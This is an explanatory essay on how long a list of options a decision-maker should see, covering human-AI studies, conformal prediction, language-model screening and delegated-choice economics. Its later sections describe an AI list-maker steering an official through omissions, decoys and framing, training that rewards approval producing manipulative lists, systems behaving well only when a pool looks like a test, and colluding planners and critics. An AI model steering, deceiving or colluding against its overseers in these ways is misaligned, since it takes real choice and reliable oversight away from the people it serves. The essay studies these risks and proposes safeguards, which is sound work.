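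If a summary did save reading time, the official could consider a slightly longer list. In the earlier model, cutting the reading time from 24 minutes per policy to 12 raises the careful official's best list length from seven policies to nine, and the average value of the chosen policy from 0.94 to 1.01.

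## Experiments with short lists made by AI systems

Most of the experiments described so far gave everyone a list of fixed length. An AI system can instead vary the length from one decision to the next, showing one option when it is clearly ahead of the rest and several when the top options are close. Researchers have tested this with people fighting simulated wildfires and with people labelling photographs.

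### A wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports perhaps the closest test to the reservoir problem. In it, 1,600 people each played ten games in which a fire spread through a forest of 100 tiles. On every turn, the player put out the fire on one burning tile, while the other fires could spread to adjacent healthy tiles. The score was the number of healthy tiles left when the fire had died out.

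An AI agent trained on 150,000 simulated games scored each burning tile by how well the game was likely to go if the player chose it. The system used these scores to pick an action set, the only burning tiles the player could select, and showed the others as faded.

The system built the action set in three steps.

1. It rescaled the scores so that the best tile had 1 and the worst had 0.
2. It drew a small random number W, usually below 0.02, and added it to every score except the best.
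3. It kept the best tile, along with every other tile whose score was now at least 1 − ε.

If q(a) is the rescaled score of action a, the number of options is therefore

k = 1 + the number of other actions for which q(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε.

The designer sets ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 1, the player can choose any burning tile. At ε = 0, the set almost always contains only the AI agent's top choice, so the agent is effectively playing alone.

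Here are two made-up turns with ε = 0.10.

| Tile | Score on turn 1 | On the list? | Score on turn 2 | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
| Q | 0.96 | Yes | 0.70 | No |
| R | 0.91 | Yes | 0.65 | No |
| S | 0.89 | About a third of the time | 0.40 | No |
| T | 0.00 | No | 0.00 | No |

The player gets three or four options on the first turn and one on the second, although ε hasn't changed. Tile S is included only if W is at least 0.01, which happens about 32% of the time. W is random because otherwise a tiny change in ε could suddenly add a tile to every list. The randomness makes the average result change smoothly with ε, so a search algorithm can look for the best value by testing a few settings and then concentrating on the promising part of the range.

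People using the system did best with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, when their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing alone and 2.31% higher than that of the AI agent alone. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so people using the system presumably lost about 30% fewer tiles than people playing alone. If so, the AI agent alone would have lost about 28% fewer. Nearly all of the improvement over unaided people therefore came from the AI agent, and the human choice added a little.

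Even that small addition is interesting because the AI agent was a much better player than the people. In the model by Donahue and colleagues, which uses a list of fixed length, a person who is clearly less accurate than the AI system usually makes the result worse. The list's variable length may be why this didn't happen here. Players had no choice when the AI agent rated one option clearly above the rest. When they did have a choice, the agent rated the options closely enough that a poor pick would probably do little harm.

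The 2.31% gain may be slightly too high because Straitouri and colleagues tried about 40 values of ε and reported the gain for the best one (the optimizer's curse). A large error is unlikely, since neighbouring values performed similarly. The difference from the AI agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

Because people could not choose outside the set, the study shows only that they did well when a system removed the other options. It does not show how well they do when a system recommends a few options and leaves the rest available. An earlier experiment by Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez compared these two designs in a task with 16 possible labels. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports that people tended to be more accurate when they had to choose from the set, provided that the model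 behind it was well calibrated.

A firefighter might refuse to work with such a system, and a public official might not be allowed to use one. The restriction also stops people from rejecting every candidate, which the reservoir official can do.

Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy game. They used the same ε on every turn, although a different value for each situation might work better. They also don't report the average number of tiles in the action sets, so we can't convert the best ε into a best k. An ε of 0.10 could mean one option or thirty, depending on how many fires are burning and how close their scores are.

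For the six reservoir policies, it would produce a list of one, E. At the official's prices, E is worth $128 million a year and the worst two are worth $115 million, so the rescaled scores are 1 for E, 0.54 for C and 0.46 for B. The official would see C only if ε were at least about 0.46. If the pool contained ten slight variations on E, an ε of 0.10 would fill the list with them, because the rule does not account for how similar the options are.

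Finding the right ε would also be hard. Straitouri and colleagues could try each value in about 400 games. A river authority adopts a policy once a decade, so it would have to choose ε using results from another task or from simulated officials.

### Sets that usually contain the right answer

The wildfire study grew out of research on classification, in which a model assigns a case to one of several categories. Suppose a model uses sensor readings from the dam after an alarm to give a probability to each of ten possible faults. It could show the engineer only the most likely fault, or always show the top three. Conformal prediction varies the number of faults shown and controls how often the list omits the right one.

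*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method. Suppose the engineer will accept an error rate α of 10% and has records of 99 past alarms with known causes.

1. For each past alarm, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true fault. A high number means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 numbers and take the one in place (99 + 1) × (1 − α), which is the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.85.
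3. For a new alarm, show every fault for which 1 minus the probability is below 0.85, so every fault with a probability above 15%.

If the model assigns a 92% probability to a blocked gate, the engineer sees only that fault. If it assigns 40%, 30% and 20% to three faults, the engineer sees all three. If no fault gets more than 15%, the list is empty.

The method guarantees that the true fault will be on the list at least 90% of the time if the new alarm is the same kind of case as the 99 old ones. In that case, the new alarm's number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the numbers are put in order, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces longer lists.

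But the 90% is an average over all alarms. The list might contain the true fault 95% of the time for common faults and only half the time for a rare leak that could destroy the dam. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may also fail in the cases with the longest lists, where the engineer most needs it.

The method needs past cases with known right answers, so it suits diagnosing a fault better than choosing among policies A, B and C.

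### When a set beats a single suggestion

Early studies assumed, with little evidence, that conformal sets would help people. In 2023, Straitouri and colleagues proposed making experts choose from a conformal set, but tested the idea on simulated experts. An earlier study by Babbar and colleagues used real people, but only 15 in each group, and the researchers picked the images by hand.

Cresswell and colleagues ran a larger trial with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. A third had no help, a third saw the model's top three labels, and a third saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right label about equally often, and people could choose a label that wasn't on their list.

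In all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three labels. In the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 55.4%. The conformal sets were shorter on average, and their length indicated the model's uncertainty. Most of the benefit came from sets with only one label. People didn't consistently work faster with either kind of list.

The model's first choice alone did better than people with conformal sets in two of the tasks. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that people would always accept a single suggestion, and that with a set they find the right label only if it is on the list. A set then beats a single suggestion when

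chance that the set contains the right label × chance that the person picks it from the set > chance that the first suggestion is right.

| Task | First choice is right | Set contains the right label | Average labels in the set | How often people must pick the right label when it is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83% | 94% | 1.7 | 89% |
| Emotions | 67% | 92% | 2.5 | 73% |
| Types of name | 91% | 98% | 1.8 | 93% |

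People met this standard for objects, which most of us recognise well. In the emotion task, they picked the right label at most about 64% of the time when it was in the set. The researchers hid the model's probabilities and ranking, so participants couldn't tell which of the two or three emotions it had rated most likely. Showing the ranking might have brought them closer to the model's 67%, but also increased anchoring.

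Cresswell and colleagues also tested whether longer sets reduced accuracy by repeating the emotion task with sets averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People did worse on comments with long sets even when they saw no list, because the comments that were hard for the model were also hard for humans. A reviewer's poor results with long lists may therefore have little to do with the length.

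The trial didn't include a group that saw only one suggestion. Zhang and colleagues included such a group in a study of 600 people, who each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help, and the others saw the model's first suggestion, its top ten or a conformal set. The model's probabilities were shown with the single suggestion and the top ten. Many photographs were blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost, which made the model less reliable.

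People got about seven labels right without help and about ten with any of the three displays, though the best display depended on the photograph.

| Photographs | One suggestion | Ten suggestions | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean but hard for the model, with a relatively short set | 56% | 65% | **74%** |
| Altered but easy for the model | **90%** | 86% | 80% |

People were only 53% accurate when using the longer sets produced for clean, hard photographs. The average length of these sets is unclear because the paper gives it as 19.5 labels in one place and 51.1 in another.

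The conformal sets did best on the altered photographs that were hardest for the model, despite their size. In one group of ten such photographs, the model's first suggestion was right for one, its top ten included the right label for two, and the conformal set included it for nine. Those sets had 91 labels on average. Nobody could weigh that many labels against one another, but a person who half-recognises an animal under the snow can scan the list for its name, which they can't do with a single wrong suggestion.

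For easier photographs, extra labels mostly gave people more chances to choose wrongly. When people mislabelled a clean photograph, their list had included the right label 60% of the time if they were given conformal sets and 80% of the time if they were given ten suggestions.

A set is therefore most useful when the AI system's top answer is often wrong, the right answer is usually on the list, and the reviewer can recognise it. Recognising the right reservoir policy takes far longer than recognising a penguin, so a list of 91 would not help the official. Participants barely noticed the difference between the displays. They would have paid about the same for each and, if anything, slightly undervalued the conformal sets.

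Later work has mostly added to the theory. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it isn't clear how a rational person should use a prediction set. An engineer who sees two possible faults knows the true one is probably among them, but their probabilities could be 45% each or 75% and 16%, and the right response might differ. Calibrated probabilities would give the engineer more information, if the model could supply them.

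*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) has several experts choose from the same kind of set and usually combines their choices by majority vote. If three experts each pick the right one of two options 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. That is a bigger gain than most changes to list length produce, but the experts still cannot choose an option that the AI system left out.

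*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reverses the order. The person proposes a set first, and an algorithm combines it with the AI system's judgement to produce a joint set. An engineer who hears a strange noise that no sensor records could then put a rare fault on the list. This also limits what earlier researchers called counterfactual harm, where someone who would have been right alone chooses wrongly because of the list.

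### Options that take longer to read

Researchers have also studied options that take longer to read than labels, such as sentences, paragraphs and computer code, though the best-known studies of list length used much weaker models than today's. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition Behaviour of Native and Non-Native English Writers*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write emails with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases at a time. More suggestions gave people more ideas but slowed them down, and non-native speakers benefited more from the longer lists. So the best number depended on whether the writer needed speed or help finding words.

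Some list lengths used in this field have little to do with how many options people compare best. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI paid people to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt in order to collect comparisons quickly. Someone who ranks nine responses supplies 36 pairwise comparisons after reading nine texts. That is efficient even if the middle of the ranking is unreliable, whereas an official needs only the top of the ranking to be right.

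For *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2022), Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues surveyed more than 100 software practitioners about automatically generated patches (corrections to code). They used the answers to set a standard for repair tools, which should produce a good patch among their first ten within an hour. The tools of the time could not meet it. But a survey like this only measures how many patches programmers are willing to review, and someone willing to review ten may still read the last five badly.

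A newer experiment tested how carefully people read what an AI system offers them. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, worked with students in a university data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and the language model GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had instructed the model to make four of them bad in specific ways:

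- a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references
- a data source that had nothing to do with the proposal
- an illogical interpretation of possible results
- a structure that didn't suit a proposal, with the hypothesis buried after a long background section.

All eight suggestions appeared at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion, and 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

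| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a flawed suggestion | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted a sound suggestion | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Writing reasons made students less likely to accept flawed suggestions. The fall was clear and appeared for all four kinds of flaw, while the small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could be chance. About 32% of the suggestions students accepted were flawed when they wrote reasons, compared with about 45% when they didn't.

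It also took longer. The median time among students who rejected at least one suggestion rose from two minutes to five, or from 15 to 37 seconds per suggestion. The extra time is very little for an official who is choosing among six policies and will probably have to explain the decision anyway.

Many of the reasons were vague. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding" and "extra evidence always nice", which would fit almost any suggestion. Students were best at explaining what was wrong with the illogical interpretation, since they could find the mistake by reading the suggestion carefully. The invented theory was harder to catch because they had to know the field or look up the references. Similarly, writing a reason might help an official notice that a policy contradicts itself, but not that its flood model is wrong.

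The students approved suggestions one by one and could accept all eight, so they didn't have to choose among them. Tao and colleagues also didn't vary the number of suggestions. But the experiment shows that people can accept most of the bad suggestions on a list of only eight, even when they have time to read the whole list.

A single recommendation can change how people judge evidence. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present in each set. Some participants saw an AI system's answer, which was right 70% of the time. They were about as accurate overall as people without help, but they needed less evidence before saying a theme was present. They needed even less when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false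 ones, but the recommendation reduced the evidence they needed just as much.

Participants who got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people working alone, and took 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for people who saw only a recommendation. If recommendations have the same effect with reservoir policies, marking one of the six as recommended by the AI system could make the official accept it on weaker evidence, and a check of average accuracy might not reveal this.

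### Language models as screeners

Language models, like people, do worse when they have more options. A model can read a pool of 200 policies in seconds, but it may choose less well if asked to pick the best few from the whole pool than from a smaller one.

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave language models between 5 and 160 candidates, exactly one of which was right. The tasks included finding the passage needed to answer a question and choosing a medical diagnosis. Accuracy fell in every task as the number of candidates grew. Asking the models to reason step by step, criticise their own answers or compare candidates in pairs sometimes raised accuracy, but it still fell as the list got longer.

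As in the card game, part of this fall comes from having more wrong options to pick. The last column of the table gives the accuracy we would expect if the model judged equally well with both numbers of candidates and each extra candidate were as easy to mistake for the right one as the original wrong ones.

| Model and task | Accuracy with 5 candidates | Accuracy with 160 | Expected with 160 from the extra rivals alone |
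|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, passages | 88% | 29% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passages | 95% | 62% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B, passages | 99% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4, diagnoses | 98.5% | 77.5% | 62% |

All four models did better than this. The estimates are rough because a model that is almost always right with five candidates makes too few mistakes to measure well. The extra candidates may also have been easier to rule out. But the falling accuracy alone doesn't show that the models compared candidates less well.

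The better evidence for that is how the order of the list affected the models' choices. The models favored candidates near the start, even though the right answers were spread evenly through the lists. With 160 candidate diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B picked one from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time, and Qwen3-30B 46% of the time. Lin and colleagues also kept the wrong candidates fixed and moved only the right one. The later it appeared, the less often Llama-3.1-8B chose it, and this effect was stronger in longer lists. This resembles the front-page advantage in the Tokyo elections, although a language model processes the entire list, while voters may stop reading.

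Long prompts alone don't explain the problem. Adding thousands of words of irrelevant text changed accuracy by only a few percentage points on average, and sometimes improved it. Stronger models also do better on long lists. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, was still 68% accurate on diagnoses with 320 candidates and 49% with 640, while the three open models were at 9% or less. Newer models may do better still, but an analyst would have to test them on long lists, since accuracy with five options is little guide to accuracy with 600.

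Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a tournament like the one that helped people in the card game, with rounds repeated until one candidate was left. With 160 passages, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 57.5% to 71%, but it took 42 calls to the model instead of one. Groups of 10 or 20 generally worked better than smaller ones. The tournament's weakness is that a good candidate eliminated in an early round can't be chosen later.

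The other remedy is to show the model the complete list several times in different random orders, collect its picks and have it choose among them. The evidence for this is confusing. Lin and colleagues report an accuracy of 76.5% in one comparison, but an average of 54.4% when they repeated the method with five sets of random orders, apparently with the same model, task and number of passages. The second figure is lower than the 57.5% from asking the model only once.

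A screener has an easier job than the models in these tests. It only has to keep the best option somewhere on the short list, and the official makes the final choice. Both remedies produce such a list as an intermediate step. Lin and colleagues found that, with random orders, the right answer was often among the collected picks, along with a few wrong ones, so the main difficulty was choosing between them. A designer could stop there and give those picks to a person.

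For the reservoir, an analyst could randomly divide the 200 policies into 20 groups of ten and ask a model to pick the best policy in each group. The two best policies would be in the same group less than 5% of the time. The official could then study the 20 chosen policies, or the analyst could have the model pick two from each group and run another round. Nobody seems to have tested how well people choose from lists made this way.

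Another way to make a short list is to ask a model for the probability that each option is best, then keep every option above some cutoff. This works only if an option's probability doesn't depend too much on what else is on the list. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested whether this holds for Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. They made almost 300,000 calls to it, mostly to sort customers' messages by what the customer wanted.

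Adding one option changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival, even when the new option was obviously irrelevant and got at most 0.1% of the probability. The odds typically changed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, depending on the kind of option added. With 255 options, the typical factor reached about 2.7 when most of the extra options came from unrelated subjects. A policy could therefore pass a 5% cutoff in one pool and miss it in another, even if neither the policy nor its main rival had changed.

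Near-copies cause a related problem. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right answer kept nearly all of its probability, but the two wordings of the wrong answer split the rest. If the same thing happened to five versions of a good policy, each might fall below the cutoff while a worse but more unusual policy stayed above it. This is another reason to remove duplicates before using a model to screen options.

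Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the effect of the other options. But the highest-scoring option was then correct 8.7 percentage points less often, and accuracy with 128 options was 69% instead of 85%. Seeing the alternatives apparently helps the model judge, even though it makes the probabilities harder to interpret. The study comes from a company and covers only one model, Jev, in detail. Other models may behave differently, since of the two that the researchers tested for comparison, one barely reacted to added options and the other reacted much more than Jev.

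When a simulation has already scored the policies, using those scores to remove the dominated ones is safer than asking a language model to do it. A language model is more useful for judging things the simulation doesn't score, such as whether the rules are clear enough for the dam's operators to follow. An analyst can also check the model's screening by adding a policy that experts consider excellent to the pool. If the model keeps that policy when it is third in the pool but drops it when it is 150th, the short list depends too much on the order of the files.

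## How whoever makes the short list can steer the choice

When an official sees only 5 of 200 policies, whoever made the list has already rejected the other 195. In most of the examples so far, the list-maker is trying to help. But a power company might supply the AI system that makes the list, or the system's developers might have trained it to produce lists that officials tend to approve. The official still makes the final choice, but the list-maker may have largely determined it beforehand.

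### Leaving options out

Suppose a farmers' association makes a short list from the six reservoir policies and wants the official to choose B, worth $121 million a year by the official's own prices. The association leaves out E and C, the only two worth more, and shows the other four. The official compares them carefully, picks B and loses $7 million a year compared with E. Every number on the list is correct, and more careful comparison wouldn't have helped.

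A list-maker who can predict the official's preferences can get almost any policy chosen by listing it with policies the official would rank lower. A list of five needs only four such policies, so this works for 196 of the 200 policies. It still works for 161 with a list of 40, and for 101 with a list of 100. A longer list is therefore a weak defence against a list-maker who chooses everything on it.

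### Adding, ordering and describing options

A list-maker can also add a decoy, an option that nobody is meant to choose. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that people chose an option more often when the set also contained a slightly worse version of it, which is called the attraction effect. Policy D from the first example would work as a decoy for C, because C dominates it and B doesn't. Adding D to a list of B and C could make C look better.

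The decoy effect is less general than it first seemed. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin, and separately Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn, reported many failures to reproduce it, especially when people saw pictures of products instead of numerical ratings. Huber and colleagues replied that the effect occurs only when people notice that the decoy is worse and don't already have a strong preference between the other two options. An official who has a table of scores but hasn't decided how much each score should count fits those conditions fairly well.

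Removing dominated options would remove D, but a list-maker could design a decoy that this rule would keep. A policy with $10 million of flood damage, 96.5% of demand met and 331 GWh of power is worse than B on flood damage and demand, but generates 1 GWh more power. None of the six policies dominates it, and it would still make B look good.

Language models may react differently. In Rajput and colleagues' test of the commercial model Jev, adding an option that resembled the wrong answer drew probability away from the wrong answer. The odds moved towards the right answer by about 10%, or 20% when the added option came first. The added options weren't clearly worse than the wrong answer, so this wasn't a full test of decoys. Still, it would be unwise to check a list for steering by having a model choose from it.

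Order matters too, as the front-page advantage in the Tokyo elections showed. A default steers the choice more strongly, because it determines what happens if the official does nothing. If policy B takes effect on Friday unless the official picks another, running out of time counts as choosing B.

Finally, the list-maker writes the descriptions. "Meets 96% of demand" and "leaves the town short in dry summers" could both be true of E. Even a neutral description can steer the official by what it includes. An explanation of why a policy came first may also lead the official to accept it on less evidence, as Benk and Miller found with word sets.

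### Steering without intent

An AI system can steer the choice without trying to. Suppose developers train a system by rewarding it when officials approve its short lists, and that officials approve 60% of lists with five strong policies and difficult trade-offs, but 90% of lists with one attractive policy and four poor ones, because the second kind is easier to choose from. Training will then favour the second kind, which is also the kind a manipulative list-maker would produce.

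Other targets also have side effects. If developers reward a system for accurate forecasts, it may favour policies with predictable results. Keeping the lake almost empty makes flood damage easy to forecast but is a bad plan for a drought. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* raises a similar worry that question-answering AI systems might lead people to ask easy and useless questions.

The official loses as much from unintentional steering as from deliberate steering, but deliberate steering may be harder to detect. If poor companions are a side effect of training, they should also appear when an analyst tests the system on a pool of options whose values are known. A system that steers deliberately might behave well whenever the pool looks like a test.

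### AI systems that only make suggestions

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI "tools", which make suggestions, would be far safer than "agents", which act. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument from his critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation, including the likely consequences and other actions that scored well.

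His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Neither step includes an instruction to get the driver to accept the route, so he saw no reason to expect deception. Programmers can build a tool whenever they can separate scoring an action from carrying it out, and he thought they could do that with nearly all modern software. A tool that needed more data could display a request for it and let people decide whether to collect it.

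This is persuasive for an ordinary reservoir program, where a simulation calculates the scores, another program sorts them into a table, and an engineer can inspect both.

*Tools versus agents* illustrates the idea with an AI system that must prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. A reviewer would easily choose between them. The choice would be much harder if both plans promised a cure and one had a hidden flaw.

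Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied that people might often be unable to judge the plans. For example, if an AI system reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may not even be able to check that the protein will fold into the predicted shape.

Requiring understandable plans creates another problem, because to find a good explanation the system has to predict what readers will believe after seeing each candidate. If it picks the explanation that leads to the best result by its own measure, that explanation could be false. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a planner can't examine every possible action, so its search method partly determines which plans it finds. Some options are therefore left off a short list before any ranking takes place.

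In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky accepted that suggestions might be somewhat safer than actions, writing that he didn't mean "to completely deny the existence of a safety differential". Another commenter, a system administrator, described how tools turn into agents in practice: once a program answers his questions reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. An operator who approves a suggested water release every night might eventually let the program release the water with as little human input as possible too.

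The disagreement is largely about whether people can check the system's output. Karnofsky's argument holds up well when they can run their own simulation or a small trial, but otherwise a list of five plans offers little more protection than a single plan. Language models also make his distinction between calculating and reporting less clear, because one model may write, rank and describe the plans after being trained on what people approve of.

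### Separate systems that propose and criticise

In 2023, Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, proposed dividing the work among several AI systems. In his open agency model, people give goals to a variety of generative models, which propose plans. Independent critics compare the plans and help people choose one. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps with limited time and budgets, and others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

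The main attraction of using several proposers and critics is that no single system has to be fully trustworthy. If one proposer leaves out the best reservoir policy, another may include it, and a critic may find a flaw that the proposer didn't mention. A poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Drexler thinks this approach suits large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, but not driving a car, where one system has to decide quickly.

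However, Drexler says that one very capable model could in principle fill any or all of these roles. If the same model proposes and criticises, it may miss the same problems in both roles. Different models can also share training data and make similar mistakes, as the study of metaphors about time suggested. A deliberately deceptive planner might get help from a deceptive critic. Drexler has argued that such collusion is fragile if people set up the systems properly, but this is hard to test before the systems exist.

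Critics make short lists too. If they cut 200 plans to five, the official has delegated the 195 rejections to them instead of to the proposer.

Later work has tried to make the checking more rigorous. In a 2024 note added to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad says that his Safeguarded AI programme, which he still considers an open agency architecture, has largely replaced that draft. The programme aims for AI systems to supply proofs that their plans meet a specification within a mathematical model of the world. People would then have to judge the model and the specification, which may be easier than judging each plan but is still a lot of work.

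### Rules for accepting a proposal

Economists have long studied how to delegate a choice to someone whose preferences differ from one's own. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) describes a principal, such as a regulator, who relies on an agent, such as a company, to propose a project. The principal can check the proposed project but doesn't know what else was available, so the principal decides in advance which kinds of project to allow.

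Suppose a power company may propose one of two new policies for the reservoir, and the official cares about the total gain.

| Policy | Gain to the company ($ million a year) | Gain to everyone else | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| N | 4 | 8 | 12 |

If the official accepts anything with a positive total, the company will propose M. If the official also requires that everyone else gain overall, the company has to propose N. But N might not be available, and then the strict rule yields nothing instead of 8. If M is always available and N is available with probability p, the lenient rule yields 8 and the strict rule yields 12p on average, so the strict rule is better when p is above two-thirds.

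In a working version of their paper, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) make the same point about company mergers. They prove that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the best rule forbids some projects that would benefit the principal. The principal loses almost nothing by forbidding a barely worthwhile project, and doing so sometimes leads the agent to propose a much better one. The principal should also demand more from projects that benefit the agent more.

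Under fairly mild conditions, the best rule allows a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from. An AI system choosing among 200 policies should therefore face a stricter rule than an engineer choosing among three.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, calculate how much a principal can lose by delegating a search to an agent. The agent examines n randomly drawn options and proposes one, which the principal accepts if its value meets a fixed minimum. With the right minimum, the principal gets on average at least half the value of choosing directly from all n, however much the agent's interests differ.

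To see why, set the bar θ so that the best of the n options clears it exactly half the time.

1. Half the time, at least one option clears the bar. The agent proposes one of them, so the principal gets at least θ. On average this contributes θ/2.
2. Now count the value above θ. When an option clears the bar, there is at least a 50% chance that no other option does, in which case the agent has to propose it. The principal therefore gets, on average, at least half the value above θ of all the options that clear it, which is at least half of what the best option alone would add.
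3. Adding the two parts gives at least half the average value of the best option.

The guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if an option's value to the agent is unrelated to its value to the principal. It approaches 74.5% for large n if the principal can also see how much the agent gains and raises the threshold accordingly.

Often the loss is much smaller. Suppose the values of the 200 reservoir policies are random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100, where 0 is no better than the current rules. The best policy is then worth 99.5 on average. If the official sets the bar at 97, at least one policy clears it 99.8% of the time. Even if the AI system always proposes the worst policy that clears the bar, the official gets about 97 on average. The bar used in the proof would be 99.7 here, and the official would end up with nothing half the time, so it is easy to set the bar too high.

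Kleinberg and Kleinberg also prove that any more elaborate procedure with a single self-interested agent, such as asking for a list and picking from it by a fixed rule, produces the same result as some rule for accepting or rejecting one proposal. An agent who knows what the official would pick from every list can choose the outcome by choosing the list. The farmers' association got policy B by showing four policies, but it could have proposed B alone. A bar of $125 million would have blocked B either way.

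A list is more useful when the list-maker can't predict the official's choice. For example, the official might know that a new housing estate makes some floods much more costly than they are in the simulation.

### Why these results may not hold for AI systems

The official needs to know how many policies the AI system really examined. A bar of 97 works well for 200 policies, but if the system examined only ten, at least one clears it only 26% of the time. The official then gets about 26 on average, although the best of ten averages 91. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the agent searched matters more than knowing how much it gains from a proposal. Two hundred files might not show a thorough search, since most could be near-copies.

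Both models also assume that the principal can judge the proposal correctly. Suppose ten of the 200 policies look nearly perfect but have a serious flaw that the official can't see. About six sound policies clear a bar of 97. If the AI system picks at random from everything that appears to clear the bar, it proposes a flawed policy 62% of the time. Raising the bar to 99 leaves only about two sound policies alongside the ten flawed ones, and the figure rises to 83%. The optimizer's curse is a similar problem that arises from chance errors in judging options, but here a persuasive description could cause the errors.

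Kleinberg and Kleinberg also assume that no proposal is worse than doing nothing. That is reasonable for many business projects, but not for a policy that could flood a town, and certainly not for the plans that worried Yudkowsky. In those cases the reviewer could accept a disaster, which is much worse than losing half of a benefit.

The official also has to stick to the bar. If the old rules expire in October and companies know the official will accept anything in September, they have a reason to wait.

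### Safeguards and the time they take

Some safeguards take none of the reviewer's time. A program can shuffle the list, remove dominated options and show every policy's scores on the same measures. The safeguards below take more time. They seem sensible, but there is little direct evidence about how well any of them works against an AI system that steers its reviewer.

The official, or a program that the list-maker doesn't control, could add a few of the 195 rejected policies to the list at random. Suppose the AI system steers the official to a policy by leaving out every better one. The table shows how often a random draw would include at least one of the better policies, assuming that each policy takes ten minutes to study and that the policies' values are evenly spaced from worst to best.

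| Rank of the policy the official is steered to | Value lost, as a share of the gap between worst and best | 1 draw (10 minutes) | 2 draws (20 minutes) | 5 draws (50 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60th | 30% | 30% | 51% | 84% |
| 20th | 10% | 10% | 19% | 40% |
| 5th | 2% | 2% | 4% | 10% |

Random draws are good at catching the most damaging steering but bad at catching small distortions. Two draws seem worthwhile for an important decision. Drawing from the 80 undominated policies would waste less time on obviously poor ones. But random draws can't reveal policies the AI system left out of the pool, or help an official who can't recognise the better policy.

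A second AI system could make its own list from the same objectives. If each system leaves out the best policy 30% of the time and their omissions are independent, both leave it out 9% of the time. If the second is a copy of the first, the figure could stay close to 30%. Reviewing five more policies would take the official another 50 minutes, but the official could instead ask each system for three. A proposer with different interests may be more useful than one with a different design. The farmers' association would leave out E, but the power company would gladly include it. Song and colleagues' theory supports the idea that different mistakes can help, but they studied one algorithm at a time, not two competing ones.

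For the reservoir, a record of what was removed might show that 120 policies were dominated and name a policy that dominates each one. A program can check all 120 instantly. The other 75 policies would each have a named representative and a reason for being left out, and checking those reasons requires judgement. If eight of them were false, checking ten at random would expose at least one about 70% of the time. At two minutes each, that takes 20 minutes. The filtering programs should write the record as they run, because a language model asked afterwards might produce plausible reasons unrelated to the actual decision.

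Publishing the reasons for leaving options out is the safeguard closest to existing practice. The Bureau of Reclamation, for instance, explained why it didn't carry forward the two rival proposals from the Colorado basin states. Published reasons let outsiders with more time do some of the checking.

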